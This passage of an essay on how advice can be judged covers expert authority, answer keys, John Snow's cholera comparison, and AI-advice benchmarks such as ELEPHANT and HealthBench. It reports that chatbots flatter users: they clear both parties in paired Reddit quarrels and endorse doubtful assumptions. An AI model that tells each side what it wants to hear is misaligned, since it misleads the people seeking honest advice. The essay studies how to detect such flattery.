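| Whether less pain is worth six months without visits (aim) | The patient | Nothing the surgeon can measure, though the patient may reconsider |
| What is causing the pain (fact) | The surgeon, using what the patient tells her | A scan, or what she finds when she operates |
| Whether the operation will reduce the pain (prediction) | The surgeon, from the results of similar operations | The patient's pain afterwards |
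| How much he will miss the grandchildren (prediction) | Probably the patient, though other grandparents may know better | How he feels during the six months |

The last row shows that the expert isn't the authority on every prediction. The recipient isn't always the authority either, even on his own future feelings. He may expect six months away to be unbearable and then find that video calls are enough.

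Suppose the surgeon puts the chance of success at 80%. One patient would give up the visits for any chance above 70%, and another would want at least 90%. The first should have the operation and the second should refuse it, and the surgeon has advised them equally well. But if the true chance is only 60%, the first patient has agreed to an operation he would have refused had he known. The mistake is in the surgeon's prediction, since the patient's aims never changed.

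A surgeon should be scored on the accuracy of her estimates. If she tells 100 similar patients that surgery has an 80% chance of helping them and 55 go ahead, about 44 of those 55 should improve if her estimate is right. The 45 refusals don't count against her. If a hospital judged surgeons by how many patients accepted their recommendations, she would have a reason to exaggerate the chance to 95%.

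Being an expert on one part of a question doesn't make someone an expert on the rest. Watson imagines a climate scientist who is right that human activity is warming the planet, but who supports a policy that public policy experts correctly say wouldn't reduce the warming much. She and the policy experts want the same thing, and she knows more about the climate, but she is wrong about what the policy would do.

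People can be confused about their own aims. A patient who insists he cares only about the pain may burst into tears when he learns about the six months. A good surgeon would mention the travel restriction before asking him to decide, and she might ask how he usually spends his summers. She would be helping him work out what he wants, but he would still judge whether she had got it right.

### Experts and the answer key

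The division assumes that someone, usually an expert, can establish the facts. A hospital checks one doctor's diagnosis by asking other doctors, and a school marks a chemistry exam with a key that chemists wrote. A critic can therefore object that the truth standard is circular, because "correct" then means "approved by experts", which only replaces the recipient's approval with someone else's.

Watson, who rejects the approval standard, supports this objection in part. He says experts alone determine the terms of a scientific debate and the methods for settling it. Even someone who claims that a Chinese laboratory created the COVID-19 virus for political warfare has already accepted from experts that viruses exist, that they spread in a certain way and that this one is harmful. Laypeople who choose between experts are therefore choosing among options that experts have defined.

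An answer doesn't become correct because experts discover it. If astronomers miscalculate the date of an eclipse, it won't happen on the date they predicted, no matter how many of them agree.

Watson mentions the old dispute between supporters of the miasma theory, who thought bad air from decomposing matter spread disease, and supporters of the germ theory, who blamed microorganisms. Both groups were experts, and both theories fitted many observations. In 1854 the physician John Snow, who thought cholera spread through water, compared houses in south London supplied by two water companies. The companies' pipes ran along the same streets, so their customers breathed the same air, but one company drew its water from a stretch of the Thames polluted by London's sewage. Over seven weeks, cholera killed 315 people per 10,000 houses supplied by that company and 37 per 10,000 houses supplied by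 the other.

Someone who believed in miasma could count those deaths as well as Snow could. William Farr, the statistician who compiled the official death records, favoured the miasma theory at the time. Most medical officials went on rejecting Snow's explanation for years, but the water was harmful all the same, so expert approval did not determine what was true.

In the *Republic*, Plato also recommends measuring, counting and weighing to avoid being ruled by appearances. A straight stick looks bent in water, and a thing looks bigger from nearby than from far away. Socrates adds that the false appearance often remains after measuring, so the stick still looks bent to someone who has just run a ruler along it. Good advice can likewise still seem wrong to someone who has checked it and knows it is right.

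People make measuring instruments, and an instrument may be faulty. Measurement is still useful in a dispute when neither side controls the instrument. For example, two people who disagree about the length of a plank can each bring a ruler from a different shop.

A prediction gives the same independence if both sides agree beforehand on what would count as success. If a doctor predicts that "your temperature will be below 37.5 degrees at noon on Thursday", she can dispute the result only by questioning the thermometer. "You will soon feel better" is too vague, because she could explain away almost any outcome.

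Some questions, such as whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour, still need an expert's judgement after every possible measurement. A hospital can ask a radiologist to read the scan without telling her which doctor gave which diagnosis, so she can't favour a friend or defer to a famous name. She can still make a mistake that everyone with her training makes, so blind judging works best when later evidence, such as a biopsy, can be used to check the judges.

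The circularity objection is strongest when a panel's opinion is the only standard available. Suppose three doctors write an answer key by majority vote, and each is independently right 90% of the time on questions with two possible answers. Their key will be right about 97% of the time. An adviser who is always right will score about 97%, while one who always gives the panel's majority answer will score 100%. Such a key can therefore identify an adviser who is much worse than the panel, but not one who is better.

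Real scoring contains errors too. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label how AI models respond to people asking for advice, for instance whether an answer validates the user's feelings. Three expert annotators labelled 450 of the answers, 150 for each of three kinds of behaviour, and GPT-4o matched the majority of them at least 83% of the time on each kind. If the annotators were right, as many as one label in six may be wrong on some measures. Such errors can mislead anyone comparing two models with nearly the same score. But they don't support the charge that the scoring is circular, because if being correct just meant matching the answer key, nobody could find a mistake in the key.

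### Testing advice without knowing the answer

A tester can sometimes show that advice is wrong without knowing the right advice. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow and a 50% chance that it will stay dry, the two figures add up to 120% instead of 100%. At least one of them must be too high by 10 points or more, whatever the true chance of rain is.

Cheng and colleagues apply this idea to quarrels. They took 1,591 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In each case, the forum had decided that the writer was not at fault. They then had GPT-4o rewrite each story from the other person's side. In one post, a daughter asks whether she was wrong to refuse to help her mother, who had told her she knew nothing. In the rewritten version, the mother asks whether she was wrong to call her daughter young and stupid during an argument about birth control.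 Google's Gemini cleared the daughter and blamed the mother, while GPT-4o cleared both.

If at least one person in each quarrel was at fault, a model that clears both has given at least one wrong verdict. A model that clears both sides in 40% of the quarrels is therefore wrong in at least one verdict in five, since it gives two verdicts per quarrel.

| Model | Quarrels in which it cleared both sides | Smallest possible share of wrong verdicts |
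|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 15% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15% | 7.5% |
| GPT-5 | 22% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 20% |
| Llama 3 8B | 68% | 34% |
| Average of all 11 models | 48% | 24% |

Cheng and colleagues ran the models between March and September 2025, so the figures don't describe the systems that people use now.

The lower limit can be far below the real error rate. Someone who tossed a coin for each person would clear both sides in about 25% of the quarrels, which would prove only that at least 12.5% of the verdicts were wrong. If exactly one person was at fault in each quarrel, about half would be wrong. An adviser who blamed everybody, or who always sided with the guilty party, would never clear both sides and so would get a perfect score. Like Socrates's questioning of the generals, the test can expose bad advisers, but passing it doesn't show that an adviser is good.

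It also depends partly on a known answer. The daughter may have been entitled to refuse, and the mother's outburst may have been forgivable, in which case clearing both was right. The assumption that somebody was at fault comes from the forum's vote. But this is a weaker assumption than trusting the forum to identify who was at fault, and it still holds if the voters sometimes blamed the wrong person.

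The rewriting is a more serious weakness. GPT-4o may have made the guilty party's story more sympathetic by leaving out something the original writer thought important. The changed story can deserve a different verdict, and an adviser who has heard only one side can reasonably say, "From what you've told me, you did nothing wrong." Cheng and colleagues had the models answer only whether the person was in the wrong, so the models couldn't add that qualification or ask what the other person would say, as a fairer adviser might have.

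When the models could answer freely, they validated the feelings of both sides in 60% of the quarrels and accepted both sides' framing of the problem in 76%. These higher figures are weaker evidence of error. A mother and a daughter can both be understandably upset, and an adviser who tells each of them so hasn't contradicted himself.

Tests that don't compare a pair of cases need someone to decide how an ideal adviser would behave. Cheng and colleagues also gave the models 3,777 statements containing doubtful assumptions, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me", and the models went along with the assumption 86% of the time. That is 36 percentage points too often if a good adviser would go along with half of such statements, or 86 points too often if a good adviser would question every one. Cheng and colleagues use the first baseline, but also report results for the second and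 leave the choice to the reader. The paired test avoids this choice because the model's answer about the daughter conflicts with its own answer about the mother.

### Rubrics, expert ratings and follow-up

Checking answers for consistency can't establish whether a user with chest pain should call an ambulance. For questions like this, developers increasingly use rubrics, lists of specific things that a good answer should or shouldn't contain. In 2025, OpenAI published HealthBench, a test for which 262 physicians wrote criteria for judging answers in 5,000 conversations about health. Another AI model checks which criteria each answer meets.

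A pleasant tone can raise a reader's overall rating of an answer, but it shouldn't affect how they grade a rubric criterion such as whether the answer told the user to call an ambulance. With a rubric, other doctors can also dispute one criterion without rejecting the rest.

But the physicians still have to decide how much each criterion is worth. Suppose an answer about chest pain gets 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 3 for asking how long the pain has lasted, and 2 for a reassuring tone. An answer that says only "call an ambulance" gets 10, and a reassuring answer that asks about the pain but doesn't mention an ambulance gets 5. If the ambulance were worth only 4 points, the reassuring answer would score higher. Physicians have good grounds for the higher weight, since they know how often chest pain turns out to be a heart attack and how quickly it can kill. They have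 less claim to decide how much a reassuring tone is worth to a frightened person. A rubric's total can combine medical facts with somebody's aims without showing which of them determined the result.

Experts on everyday personal problems are even harder to identify. The raters in *When AI Gives Advice* qualified by reporting that they worked as teachers, recruiters, counsellors, personal trainers or in similar jobs, and the researchers admit that they may not technically be experts. In the first study, 161 of them judged replies to Reddit users who were struggling with self-discipline. Each rater read two posts with four replies apiece, scored every reply, suggested an improvement to it and ranked the replies twice, in about 21 minutes. They didn't know which replies came from an AI, which removes one source of prejudice but doesn't give a recruiter any special knowledge of why someone struggles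 with self-discipline.

The ranking also depended on what the researchers asked. In the second study, 49 raters compared AI-edited versions of the same advice. When asked which was best overall, they ranked a human reply edited by the AI alone first. When asked to imagine somebody following the advice for several months and rank the long-term benefit, they put AI advice edited by AI first. Neither ranking is necessarily mistaken, because one reply may be more encouraging now and another more useful after several months.

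The second question asks for a prediction, so the raters were in the position of the cook before the banquet.

Following up with people lets us judge advice by what happened rather than by an expert's forecast, but it requires a comparison group. Most people who ask for help with self-discipline do so at a low point, and many would do better a few months later without any advice. If 60 of 100 people who consulted a chatbot are keeping to their plans by spring, but so are 58 of 100 similar people who consulted nobody, the chatbot probably made little difference. Assigning people to advisers at random, as Luettgau and colleagues did in their trial of personal advice, makes the groups comparable.

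A follow-up also needs an outcome to measure, and which outcome to choose depends on the person's aims. Advice to leave a well-paid job might lower someone's income and raise her happiness. The simplest solution is to ask her before the conversation what she hopes to achieve and measure that. Asking beforehand also avoids a problem with Protagoras's fee, which his pupils set only after his lessons had changed what they valued. But some of the best advice changes people's aims for good reasons. A student who asks how to get into law school may learn that he would hate being a lawyer, and this helpful advice would count as a failure if judged by the aim he wrote down beforehand. Researchers could ask such people which aim they now stand by and why, but they would be relying on a judgement that the adviser helped to form.

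### Moral advice

Suppose a man asks whether to lend his brother money again. An adviser replies that the brother never repaid the last three loans, that the brother will sulk for a month if refused, and that the man owes him nothing. Bank statements can confirm the first claim, and the man could test the second by refusing and seeing how long his brother sulks. Neither method can settle the third claim. Nor is that claim simply a report of what the man wants, since he may want to keep his money and still wonder whether he ought to.

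Moral realists hold that there are moral truths that don't depend on anyone's opinion. They can apply the truth standard to the third claim as it stands, because either the man owes his brother something or he doesn't. They can treat a vote on Reddit, a panel of philosophers and the man's own conscience as fallible evidence. Realists can therefore explain how a whole society could have been mistaken in approving of slavery, even if everyone whose opinion counted in that society agreed. But they can't measure obligations directly, so a realist who scores moral advice has to use somebody's considered judgement as the answer key, and she should trust the result much less than a score in arithmetic.

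People who deny that there are such truths disagree about what we are doing when we make moral claims. Error theorists, such as the philosopher J. L. Mackie, think that we are trying to state moral facts but that there are none. On their view, "you did something wrong" is false of everybody, so on one reading "you did nothing wrong" is true of everybody. If verdicts were scored for truth, a chatbot could then get a perfect score by telling both sides of every quarrel that they did nothing wrong. An error theorist would do better to leave the moral verdicts unscored and check the rest of the advice, including whether it helps people get what they want and live with one another.

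Expressivists think that a moral verdict mainly expresses an attitude, such as disapproval, and doesn't describe a fact. They can still fault GPT-4o's answers to the mother and the daughter, because someone who disapproves of an insult when the victim reports it, but not when the person who said it does, has no settled attitude to insults. Cheng and colleagues similarly take their result as a sign that the models lack a consistent moral judgement, without needing to say which judgement would be true.

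Cheng and colleagues' attempts to fix the problem suggest that factual accuracy and moral consistency are fairly separate. A version of Llama 70B tuned for truthfulness still cleared both sides in 62% of the quarrels, compared with 67% for the ordinary version. They also trained models to favour particular values, and the best of these, which favoured responsibility, cleared both sides in 23%. An expressivist could count that as an improvement straight away. A realist would first want to know whether the model was now blaming the right people, since a model that gave too much weight to responsibility might be consistently harsh.

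Relativists hold that moral claims are true or false only relative to something, such as a community. The restricted version of Protagoras's doctrine is relativism about justice. Relativism makes scoring easier, because a researcher can find out whether advice is right for a community by asking its members what they accept. On this view, a Reddit vote is a reasonable answer key for people who share the voters' norms, which Cheng and colleagues say are largely Western and American, but a poor one for others. The researcher still has to decide which community counts when the mother grew up in one country and the daughter in another.

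If moral truth is relative to each person, a chatbot can truthfully tell both the mother and the daughter that they did nothing wrong, so the paired test finds no error. But people who ask whether they were in the wrong often haven't made up their minds. Until the mother does, she has no opinion for the answer to match, and whatever she ends up believing will be true for her. The chatbot's answer would then be no better than one from a friend, a stranger or a coin toss.
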